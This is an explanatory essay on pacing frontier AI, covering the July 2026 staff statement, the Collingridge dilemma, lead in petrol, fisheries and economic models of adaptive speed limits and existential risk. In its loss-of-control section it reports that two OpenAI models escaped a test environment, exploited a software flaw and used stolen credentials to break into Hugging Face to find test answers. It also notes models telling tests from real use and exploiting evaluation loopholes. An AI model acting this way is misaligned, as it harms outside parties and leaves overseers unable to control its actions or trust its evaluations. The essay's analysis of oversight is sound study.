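# Keeping Control of a Technology While Pacing Its Development

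## What are control and pacing, and what could be lost?

Pacing a technology means deliberately limiting how fast it advances, usually to give work on its dangers time to catch up. The best-known call to pace AI came on July 28, 2026, when more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If that happens, capabilities may grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and society "may need the option to buy time". But every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

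The list later grew to 1,386 people. It includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Ordinary staff signed in smaller proportions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports the statement, reprinted a first-day count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that put the share at about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. He also noticed that nobody prominent from Elon Musk's xAI had signed. So the list is good evidence that many of the people who direct AI research are worried, but much weaker evidence that the industry as a whole is.

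A slowdown makes a technology safer only if people use the time to work out what the risks are, build safeguards and get companies to adopt them. At the end, somebody also has to judge whether speeding up again is safe. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* makes the related point that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. All of this work requires people who still understand the technology and whose decisions still bind the companies building it. Much of the case for pacing depends on whether such people will be there when they are needed, which the signatories did not discuss.

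### Some terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Developers train one by running enormous quantities of data through a program on specialised chips and adjusting the program's internal settings until its output improves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

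Inference means running the finished model, which happens whenever somebody asks it a question. It also takes computing power, and in 2025 developers made large gains in mathematics, software and science by letting models compute for longer before answering. This complicates pacing, because a limit on training alone would still let developers improve performance this way.

The signatories worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic wrote in June that it had not reached the full version, in which a system designs and develops its successor without people, and that nobody should treat it as inevitable. But by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. People still chose most of the problems and reviewed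 code. Anthropic reported that this review had become a bottleneck, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to remove the review.

### Pacing, pausing and the "pacing problem"

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability arrive in a given jurisdiction. Under this definition, pacing includes both slowing development and pausing it completely. The group treats a full pause as a stopgap until better measures are ready.

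The signatories want different things. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that they did not want a pause but wanted the option to slow down later. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote when signing that survival requires coordinating "to slow down the race". The word "pacing" is loose enough to cover both positions, which helps explain its popularity. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called it "anodyne" and pointed out that in August, OpenAI had paused some of its work and Anthropic was holding back some releases, but neither company was stopping.

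Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, had a harsher complaint. The statement says the time should be used to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Soares asked what good security measures would do against machines that improve themselves, and how oversight solves the problem. Even on a less pessimistic view than his, a slowdown only delays the danger if the safeguards people build during it cannot work on the systems that come after it.

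Views also differ on how much is missing. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require American companies to pace themselves today, with almost no preparation, though preparation would make the result cheaper and more effective. This conflicts less with the signatories' view than it seems to, because they were writing about progress across the whole frontier, which includes China, and a US order does not bind Chinese developers.

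The older phrase "pacing problem" causes confusion. Lawyers use it when technology moves faster than governance and regulation, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, told ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). Marchant (2011) wrote in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that some problems end up under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful oversight. American food law is a good example of obsolete rules. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon had reason to think that half of all chemicals might do so at very high doses, but the courts required regulators to follow the law's wording, and Congress did not fix it until 1996.

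The pacing problem arises when law changes too slowly to keep up with technology. A society could respond by speeding up the law or by pacing, which means slowing down the technology. But solving the pacing problem does not guarantee control. A country could update its AI rules every month, and so have no pacing problem, but still employ nobody able to tell whether a company was following them.

### What it takes to reduce a risk

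*Social Control of Technological Risks*, by Edward Parson, an environmental law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, helps describe what such a country would lack. Parson argues that managing a risk takes both knowledge and control. Knowledge means knowing what the risks are, which activities influence them and how. Control combines technical competency, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Parson focuses on the tension between the two over a technology's life, best known as the Collingridge dilemma.

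Parson's ingredients, slightly rearranged, are knowledge, technical means, legal authority and willingness. Together, these four make up a society's risk-control capacity. Willingness is somewhat broader than Parson's political support because it includes the readiness of companies and officials to use powers they already have.

Car exhaust shows how the parts depend on one another. Los Angeles had smog before anyone understood its chemistry, which the scientist Arie Haagen-Smit worked out in the 1950s. Until then, even a government with full legal power over cars would have had no good reason to regulate their exhaust. Once the cause was known, carmakers still needed devices that cut emissions, and inspectors needed instruments to measure them. An inspector with good instruments but no power to keep a dirty model off the market can only publish the readings. Even with that power, the inspector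 achieves nothing if the agency's head is too afraid of the carmakers to let it be used.

The means of control can also fail without anyone noticing. Until American regulators caught it in 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution fully only while the test was running. The regulators had the law, expertise and will to enforce limits, but for years they relied on false measurements.

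Having a weak part is different from losing one altogether. Parson's study of nuclear power and civil aviation suggests that strength in one place can make up for weakness in another. Engineers cannot calculate every way a reactor might fail, so they build in layers of redundant protection. They can do this because there are few reactors, competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone objects in principle to strict safety rules.

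Control went less smoothly with cars. As Parson puts it, "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first", and the clean-up came later. Parson still counts such late control as a success, provided the damage does not suddenly become catastrophic or irreversible in the meantime. People who want to pace AI doubt that this condition will hold for AI. Parson also lists AI among the harder cases, where one name covers so many different activities that regulators struggle to identify the risks and to aim rules at them.

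All four parts appear in the July statement. The signatories fear for people's ability to understand AI systems, describe a lack of technical and governance tools, and say that competition discourages restraint. They request only the tools, meaning technical means and something close to authority. Better tools might also increase willingness, because a company that can verify its rivals' restraint has less to fear from restraining itself. Their effect on knowledge is harder to see, since a government could have excellent tools for slowing development and not know when to use them.

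### Two kinds of control

Control has two meanings in arguments about AI. One is society's control of the technology, meaning the ability of governments, companies and citizens to steer how AI develops and how people use it. The other is an operator's control of a particular AI system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes losing the second kind as a state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the outcome.

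Experts disagree on how bad things must get before they count as "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from laws, consensus statements and research papers. The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as leaving no clear path to regaining it, while the European Union's code of practice for AI developers does not necessarily treat it as irreversible. Stix and colleagues distinguish three levels of severity. People can contain a "deviation" fairly easily, and a "bounded" loss with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

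A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed a break-in by two of its models. Nolan reported that they escaped a closed test environment, found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself, which puts the episode near the bottom of Stix and colleagues' scale. But it did so days before OpenAI connected the activity with its own testing, so the operator was slower than the victim to find out what the models had done. In February the *International AI Safety Report*, using evidence published before December 2025, had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control, and the breach does not overturn that judgment.

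Either kind of control can fail while the other survives. Every AI system might obey its operator perfectly while the companies race in a direction that no government can change. A government can also control products that their makers have trouble controlling. In 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. But a rule about releases would not have covered one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach, an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

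Trouble with individual systems can also weaken society's control of the technology, most obviously by distorting what society knows about it. The *International AI Safety Report* records that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. Like the emissions regulators, a government that relies on those evaluations would still have its powers but would be using wrong measurements.

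Control can also be lost more slowly, without any machine misbehaving. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates active loss of control, in which a system circumvents or opposes human oversight, from passive loss, in which people hand important decisions to AI because competitors do so or because they trust its judgment. An agency that has delegated its safety reviews for ten years may still have the legal right to take them back but nobody left who can do them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues for focusing on what humans can no longer do, since people can lose control without any AI gaining it. This framing fits society's control well, but it is broad. The paper's examples include biased facial recognition and recommendation systems that radicalise users, and a concept that wide makes it hard to say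 when control has been lost.

Accidents can instead strengthen willingness. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In September the sponsors of three state AI laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Such alarm can fade, but a slowdown might have to last for years.

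### Who holds the capacity

Developers have most of the knowledge about their models and the most direct means of controlling them. They can examine a model before anyone outside has heard of it, and they can stop a training run. They also have commercial reasons to keep what they learn to themselves. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of frontier models, but the *International AI Safety Report* describes such efforts as still largely voluntary.

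Governments hold the authority, and some developers want them to use it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Altman wanted government to control the pacing tools and make the decisions, so that no single company would be in charge. But more than one government is involved. California, for example, has its own law requiring frontier developers to identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control.

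Outside evaluators can check developers' claims without owning the product, if the developers give them access. The AI Futures Project wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees, an arrangement called embedded evaluation. Even with good access, tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use.

Insurers could add financial pressure by charging careless companies more or refusing to cover them. But insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and there are no such records for the most serious AI accidents.

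The public supplies much of the willingness, through votes and through what people buy and use. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, pointed out that democratic decisions about pace are impossible if the public and policymakers lack information, most of which is held by the developers. Many of the voters who would have to support a slowdown might also lose money from it, since Axios put the share of American wealth tied to AI-linked stocks at a record one-third.

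None of these groups can do the job alone. OpenAI deactivated its research prototype, but it cannot make a rival deactivate one. A government can order the rival to do so, but it would depend on the rival or an evaluator to learn that the prototype existed. So capacity can disappear even while each group keeps its own share, for example if developers shut evaluators out or officials can no longer understand what evaluators tell them.

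## Why does a technology become harder to control as it spreads?

The best-known account of why a technology becomes harder to control is the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they do know, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

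A technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, even with better research, because many of them depend on events that have not happened yet. A chemist in 1900 could have analysed a car's exhaust, but the smog over Los Angeles depended on millions of people buying cars and on the city growing in a way that made them drive. Without evidence of harm, a government also has difficulty justifying restrictions to people who want the product now.

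### How a technology becomes entrenched

Entrenchment makes a technology more expensive to change, because other technologies and institutions adjust to it and would have to change as well. Replacing the petrol engine, for example, affects refineries, garages, commuters and fuel taxes. Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be mistaken. Entrenchment raises that cost year by year, usually without anyone intending it.

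His study of electricity planning describes one way this happens, which he called the "hedging circle". Planners have to order power stations years before they open, without knowing how much electricity people will want. They will be blamed for blackouts if they build too little, whereas building too much leaves some expensive plant idle. So they assume generous growth and order more of the large central stations they already know how to build. Consumers then adjust to the plentiful supply, perhaps by installing electric heating, and demand rises. The forecast appears to have been right, and the next round of planning starts from a bigger system.

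Small local generators or better insulation seem risky to planners, who judge a mistake by how far it leaves them short of the forecast. This can happen without anyone being greedy or incompetent. The case is hard to fit with the simple form of the dilemma, which assumes that knowledge improves as a technology ages. Here the planners do not learn from experience, and the technology's use helps to produce the evidence in its favour.

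Collingridge found other obstacles to control. Competing firms or countries may put all their effort into improving the same design and stop looking at alternatives. Experts commissioned by large organisations tend to be too optimistic about those organisations' projects. Some technologies are inflexible from the start because they come in large units, take years to build, and need a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

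### Lead in petrol

Collingridge also worked on lead, which oil companies added to petrol to prevent "knock", a fault in the way fuel burns in an engine. *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (McEvoy, 1979), a doctoral thesis that Collingridge supervised, attributed more than 90% of the lead in the air to car exhaust. The effect of this lead on people was much less clear.

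The American toxicologist Robert Kehoe had been the leading authority on lead since the 1930s. From studies of workers in the lead industry, he concluded that lead did harm only above 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. City dwellers in Britain typically had between 10 and 25, which seemed to leave a comfortable margin. Kehoe also found levels of up to 15 in Mexican villagers who lived far from any industry, and took these to be natural and therefore safe. The geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the natural level should be nearer 0.2. If so, even the villagers were contaminated, and comparing city dwellers with them could not show that the city dwellers' levels were safe.

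Some studies had linked low levels of lead to poorer intelligence and behaviour in children. McEvoy thought most of the evidence on low-level harm was barely circumstantial, and concluded that any decision would have to be made in "gross ignorance". But waiting for proof might mean permanent damage to children. Since nobody knew the benefits of cutting exhaust lead, McEvoy could not compare them with the costs, and instead calculated what each method would cost per microgram of lead removed from people's blood. A minister could treat that sum as an insurance premium and decide whether it was worth paying.

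Britain kept leaded petrol on general sale for another twenty years, until the end of 1999. Health authorities now recognise no safe level of lead in blood. Collingridge called the danger of letting a few experts dominate a field the "Kehoe problem", because Kehoe's mistaken threshold had shaped policy for decades.

The beginning of this story does not fit Collingridge's dilemma, though the rest seems to. According to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson told a conference in 1925 that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease. The BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* recounts that other alarmed scientists urged the US government to investigate. Other additives that prevented knock were already known, but lead promised more profit, according to a history of the fuel published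 by Environmental History. Hardly any cars depended on lead in 1925, so the dilemma does not explain why the companies went ahead despite credible warnings and available alternatives.

### Profit and uncertain evidence

A better explanation comes from fisheries. In *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation*, Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters (1993) argued that people overexploit natural resources because wealth, or even the prospect of it, brings political power, which those who stand to profit use to keep exploitation going. Uncertainty helps them. Fish stocks rise and fall naturally, and nobody can run a controlled experiment on an ocean, so early signs of overfishing look much like a bad year, and at least one respectable scientist will nearly always read the data optimistically.

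State scientists warned early on that the California sardine catch could not grow without limit, and they recommended an annual quota. The fishing industry opposed it and found scientists willing to state that overfishing such a species was virtually impossible. The fishery collapsed, and experts were still arguing about the cause in 1993. Similarly, Kehoe, the expert who reassured people about lead in gasoline, was also medical adviser to the company that sold the additive.

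Ludwig and colleagues also describe a "ratchet effect". A run of good years encourages owners to buy more boats. When catches return to normal, the owners cannot cover their costs, and the government subsidises them to save jobs. The subsidies keep the fleet from shrinking back to its earlier size. This is another example of entrenchment, but here the industry asks the government to help maintain it.

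The essay differs from Collingridge mainly in suggesting that more knowledge may not help much. It points out that farmers in Sumer had ruined their soil with salt from irrigation some 3,000 years ago, and that a scientist's warning in 1899 that irrigation would do the same in California was ignored. If AI followed this pattern, a slowdown could produce excellent safety research and still end in an argument about what the research meant, with a lot of money on one side.

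It is a two-page essay, however, and most of its cases are failures. Its claim that overexploitation is inevitable is hard to reconcile with its own account of Pacific salmon. After the salmon had declined for decades, managers let more fish spawn and reduced fishing on the high seas, and Alaska then had record catches. Favourable ocean conditions also helped somewhat. Powerful interests can lose these arguments, though in this case they lost only after many stocks had disappeared.

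### Does technology escape human direction?

Some writers go further and claim that nobody is really in charge. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that "technique", the search for the most efficient method in every activity, had become autonomous. In his view, people feel obliged to adopt a more efficient method once it exists, so the politicians and engineers who appear to be choosing are mostly going along.

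The American political theorist Langdon Winner developed the idea more cautiously in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. He also described a "technological imperative", in which a large system needs fuel, trained staff and supporting infrastructure, and society supplies them without ever having decided that it wanted all of this. The book's distributor, Penguin Random House, sums up the fear as "a permanent bondage to our own inventions".

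The hedging circle resembles reverse adaptation, since households come to want the electricity that the power stations were built to supply. But Collingridge thought planners could escape it by planning differently, and most scholars of technology would agree. Andrew Feenberg's *Critical Theory of Technology* treats the real issue as a choice among possible technologies and paths of progress, a choice people miss if they can only be for or against technology. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* notes that academics now generally think society shapes technology, while almost every influential American who talks about AI presents it as fundamentally out of control. Presenting AI this way may itself do some harm, because people have little reason to try to steer a technology if they believe nobody can.

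Decades of reasonably successful regulation also count against the strongest version of the claim, and Parson considers them enough to refute it. But even when somebody chose a technology, the people affected by it may have had no say. A few companies chose leaded petrol, for example, and a parent living beside a busy road in 1975 could do little about it.

Winner suggested "epistemological luddism", which means disconnecting from a technology for a while to find out what has come to depend on it. This is one of the few direct ways for a society to learn whether it could still do without the technology before it is forced to.

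### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out. Genus and Stirling's main complaint is that many people cite him only for the dilemma. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that human knowledge is always fallible, so people will make mistakes about technology however carefully they study it. It therefore makes more sense to choose technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct than to try to predict everything.

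This means preferring options that lose little money if they turn out badly, and paying to keep alternatives available even when one design is ahead. It also means checking constantly for errors, to find and fix them sooner. A utility that plans ten small power stations can stop after three if demand is lower than expected. If it has half-built one enormous station, it can only finish it or write it off. The small stations will probably produce more expensive electricity, and Collingridge accepted that flexibility often means giving up economies of scale.

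He also distinguished between correcting a particular error and changing a technology's whole direction, and AI illustrates the difference. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. Even if every model stayed on its developer's servers, changing the industry's direction would be much harder than withdrawing a model, because frontier AI needs vast sums of money and specialised data centres, both of which Collingridge counted as signs of an inflexible technology.

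The remedy has weaknesses. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) observes that flexibility in practice often means only periodic evaluation. A committee can review a technology every two years and still have no means of changing it. Collingridge also wanted interest groups to share decision-making power, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained who should count as affected or how weak groups would get their way against strong ones. They add that small steps are poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which call for large and rapid transformation.

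With the most dangerous technologies, small steps help only if the errors along the way are small too, because people have to survive a mistake to learn from it. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann rejects the whole attempt to solve the dilemma. In *A forensics of wishing*, he argues that anyone who sees it as a problem awaiting a solution has already started to treat the future as something people can design. That is a useful warning against overconfidence, but it gives little guidance to a government deciding whether to license a product.

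### Time, knowledge and power

The dilemma also depends on assumptions that are easy to miss. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) identify three, about time, knowledge and power, and doubt that any of them still holds.

The assumption about time is that a technology moves in a line from the laboratory to the market, from an early stage to a late one. Collingridge was not very specific about where the early stage ends. AI can be in both stages at once. Offices and schools may already depend on existing models while a far more capable one is still in training. A regulator might then have a good chance of influencing the new model but very little chance of removing the old ones.

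Liebert and Schmidt object that Collingridge counts only predictions of consequences as knowledge. Much modern research has a practical purpose from the start, and people can discuss that purpose long before anyone can predict the results. This helps in some cases. For example, people don't need to forecast the effects of automating AI research to ask whether companies should be attempting it. But leaded petrol was meant to make engines run better, and discussing that purpose would not have revealed that it harmed children.

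The assumption about power is that control comes from outside, mainly from governments passing laws. Liebert and Schmidt would also count researchers, who can change a technology from within while it is still taking shape. The AI company employees who signed the July statement are in this position. They know some of what outsiders don't, but they still turned to the government, evidently because they did not think they could set the pace alone.

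### When late action stops working

Collingridge argued that late control is slow and expensive. In some systems, it may not work at all. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) treats AI as a complex system, one with many interacting parts whose overall behaviour is hard to infer from the parts. Such systems can grow very fast, take in their own outputs as inputs, and pass failures from one network to another. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen argue that in these conditions the case for a strong intervention may weaken over time, even as the evidence of danger improves.

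One analogy is a pandemic in which infections double every three days and health workers can trace up to 1,000 cases. If the government acts at 100 cases, it has about ten days before infections exceed that limit. A month after the hundredth case, there are about 100,000. Officials know far more about the disease by then, but tracing, which would have stopped it earlier, is close to useless. They might reasonably close the border in the first week on thin evidence, yet refuse to close it in the tenth even though the evidence is now excellent.

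How far this applies to AI depends on the kind of harm. Exhaust fumes do not reproduce, so cleaning up cars was worth doing even decades late. A harmful model that thousands of people have copied is more like the virus, and so is a fault that has spread from a widely used model into the products built on it. Biased decisions by a single company's hiring software are more like the exhaust, because they stop when the company turns the software off. Kolt and colleagues say only that a similar dynamic could apply to AI, which seems about right given their evidence.

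They want policymakers to have the resources to act early and on a large scale, under rules that change as new information arrives. The AI frameworks they reviewed include ways to update the rules but do not specify what information should prompt a change. For instance, it is unclear what the European Union would have to learn before adding a use of AI to its list of high-risk systems. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, since nobody can write a rule for every contingency. But it leaves officials to decide in the moment how much evidence is enough, and the companies they regulate will usually ask them to wait for more.

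## What is delay worth if control may weaken in the meantime?

Companies that ask a regulator to wait for more evidence are sometimes right. Anyone facing an irreversible decision can gain by waiting for more information, and economists call this gain option value. But the information only helps if the regulator can still act on it. Several recent economic models address how fast a society should let a dangerous technology advance, and most of them assume the regulator will still be able to act.

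### A speed limit that moves

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) start from two ways of learning about a technology. People can learn by doing, which means scaling it up and seeing what happens, or by waiting for effects to show up at the existing scale. Doing is risky because, in their model, nobody can scale the technology back down, while waiting postpones the benefits. Learning some facts requires both. If a drug harms one patient in ten thousand after five years, doctors will find out only if many people take it and five years go by.

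In the model, a firm chooses the technology's scale, ℓₜ, in each period t, and the scale can never fall. The technology is either good (θ = 1), so society gains more as the scale grows, or bad (θ = 0), so society loses more. At the start nobody knows which. The firm's payoff is a convex function of society's payoff, v(θ, ℓ). This means the firm captures too much of a large gain or bears too little of a large loss, so it is more willing to gamble than society is. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, who cannot tell how much more the firm knows or how willing it is to gamble.

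Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit rather than a tax on growth or a permanent ceiling. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it ran the project itself with only its own information, and makes that the cap, cₜ. The firm pays nothing as long as ℓₜ ≤ cₜ, and faces an infinite penalty above it. The cap changes as the regulator learns. For instance, a health regulator might let ten hospitals use an AI system for prescribing in its first year, then allow a hundred in the second year if patients do well, or keep the number at ten if the results are unclear.

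Theorem 1 is about the worst case. Every rule works badly with some kind of firm, and its guarantee is what society gets with the worst one:

min over F and U of E[Σ βᵗ⁻¹ v(θ, ℓₜ)]

Here F is how the firm learns, U is what it wants, and β is a number below 1 that gives later periods less weight. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule has a better guarantee than the adaptive speed limit. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case no rule can beat the regulator's own best plan, which the cap enforces. A firm with private knowledge cannot make things worse. Under the cap, it can depart from the plan only by going slower, and because it likes gambling more than society does, news that makes it hesitate would make society hesitate too.

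A good rule must also be time-consistent, meaning that the regulator will still want to carry it out when the time comes. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe three ways a policy can fail this test. A firm that expects the regulator to revise the rule may speed up or stop to influence the revision. The regulator may learn enough to rule out the kind of firm it had designed the rule for. Or the technology may grow until the regulator loses the incentive to follow through, which is close to what Collingridge meant by entrenchment. For example, a minister who promised to freeze a technology if it proved harmful may no longer want to once every hospital uses it.

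If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee (Theorem 2). A rule is time-consistent here if the regulator could never replace the rest of it with something at least as good for society whatever the firm is like, and better in some cases. Suppose the regulator added a subsidy that grew as the firm approached the cap. The subsidy would draw the firm towards the cap, so the regulator would later want to flatten it and let the firm stop sooner. A plain cap avoids this problem because the regulator would choose it again at each date.

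This result about willingness is useful but narrower than it sounds. The regulator in the model always wants what society wants, with no lobbying by companies and no elections that replace its head. The model also assumes that the infinite penalty always works, so the regulator never loses the technical means or legal authority to impose it. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1872 that people should check the progress of machines "while we can still check it", but in their model the regulator can always do so. They leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would monitor and enforce them.

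In a short extension of the model, a bad technology can turn into a good one, for example because safety researchers fix it or legislators pass suitable rules. The rate at which this happens, λ(ℓ, t), never rises with scale, since harms are harder to mitigate once a technology is large. Delay then brings repairs as well as information, and the adaptive speed limit is still the best rule. The model puts no condition on how the rate changes over time, so λ could fall over the years even if the technology stays the same size, perhaps because a safety team breaks up or an agency loses its engineers. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not explore this case, in which each further year of waiting would bring fewer repairs than the last.

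### How the value of delay depends on control

In an example with invented numbers, a technology has a 0.8 probability of being good, in which case it benefits society by 10 in each period of use. Otherwise it is bad and harms society by 40 per period. There are two periods, and if a company deploys the technology now, the technology stays in use for both.

Alternatively, the regulator can make everyone wait for one period, during which it becomes clear whether the technology is good or bad. A good technology then goes into use for the remaining period. If the technology is bad, the company still wants to release it, and the regulator stops it with probability q.

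| What turns out to be true | Probability | Deploy now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology is good | 0.8 | 20 | 10 |
| It is bad and the regulator can stop it | 0.2 × q | −80 | 0 |
| It is bad and the regulator cannot stop it | 0.2 × (1 − q) | −80 | −40 |
| Expected value | | 0 | 8q |

The value of delay is proportional to q, the chance that the regulator can still stop a bad technology when the delay ends. With full control, waiting is worth 8. If the regulator has only an even chance of stopping a bad technology, waiting is worth 4. If q is zero, waiting is worth nothing, even though the regulator knows by then exactly what will happen.

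The value of waiting is proportional to q only because deploying now happens to break even. If the technology were good with probability 0.9, deploying now would be worth 10 and waiting at most 9, so delay would be a mistake even with perfect control. If the probability were 0.7, waiting would be worth 12q − 5, which is negative unless q is above about 0.42. A regulator that expects q to be lower than that should end the project at the outset, if it can do so permanently. So a regulator that expects to lose control has a reason to act more drastically now.

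The example also assumes that nobody can withdraw the technology after deployment. Suppose instead that one period of use also reveals the truth, and that the regulator can then withdraw a bad technology with probability r. Deploying now is worth 8r, and waiting is worth 8(q − r) more. The advantage of waiting depends on how much easier it is to stop a technology before people depend on it than afterwards. Entrenchment makes r smaller than q, but the gap may be small for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, and r could even exceed q if the regulator loses staff or authority while it waits.

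Economists who study how fast to adopt a risky technology disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how society learns about it. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, summarises two models. In Acemoglu and Lensman's 2024 model, society learns about the risks as time passes, and gradual adoption is best. In Joshua Gans's 2025 model, society learns from adoption, which generally favours going faster. These results are compatible because waiting makes much more sense if information arrives anyway than if it comes only from use.

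Both kinds of learning have happened with AI. In 2023, the signers of an open letter asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the request looks premature in hindsight, because people have since learned a great deal from scaling, without significant harm. The current version of their paper dates from June 2, 2026, about seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. One contained incident does not prove them wrong, but people did learn something about the dangers by doing.

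### Could going faster be safer?

The discussion so far assumes that delay is safe while it lasts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider a world that is already dangerous. They study existential catastrophes, which kill everyone or do permanent damage on a similar scale. The hazard rate, δ, is the chance per unit of time that one occurs, given that none has occurred yet. If X is the sum of δ over all future time, the chance that civilisation survives is e⁻ˣ.

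Suppose that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. Then each level adds its hazard multiplied by the time spent there:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. For instance, a stage with a hazard of 1% a year adds 0.2 to X if it lasts 20 years and only 0.1 if it lasts 10. Standing still is the worst option, because a constant hazard, however small, eventually catches up with everyone. In their model, growth also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

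This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but it applies less to slowing frontier AI. In the 2024 abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner specify a "sector-neutral acceleration", meaning that everything speeds up together, vaccines as well as viruses. A government that paces AI while medical research continues is slowing one sector rather than all of them.

The result also changes if the danger comes from making discoveries rather than from living with them. Training an AI model with unknown abilities might be dangerous in this way. If the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress, going slower spreads the same risk over more years and has no direct effect on the total. If the hazard rises faster than speed, perhaps because running several risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, going slower can reduce the total risk.

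Control matters most in another of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's cases, in which safety policy improves on its own timetable, whatever technology does. The hazard is A × (1 + t)⁻², where A is the level of technology and grows as (1 + t)ᵏ, so better policy steadily reduces the hazard from any given level of technology. With k at 0.5, the total risk X is 2 and civilisation has about a 14% chance of surviving. With k at 1.5, technology outruns policy (the pacing problem), X is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Faster growth reduces risk most reliably if policy responds to it, and a government that has lost the means or the authority to tighten its rules cannot respond, however rich its citizens are.

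The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, roughly estimated what would be lost by waiting. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. He puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both risks, another year of delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily keep lowering the risk by that much for years, though perhaps not for decades.

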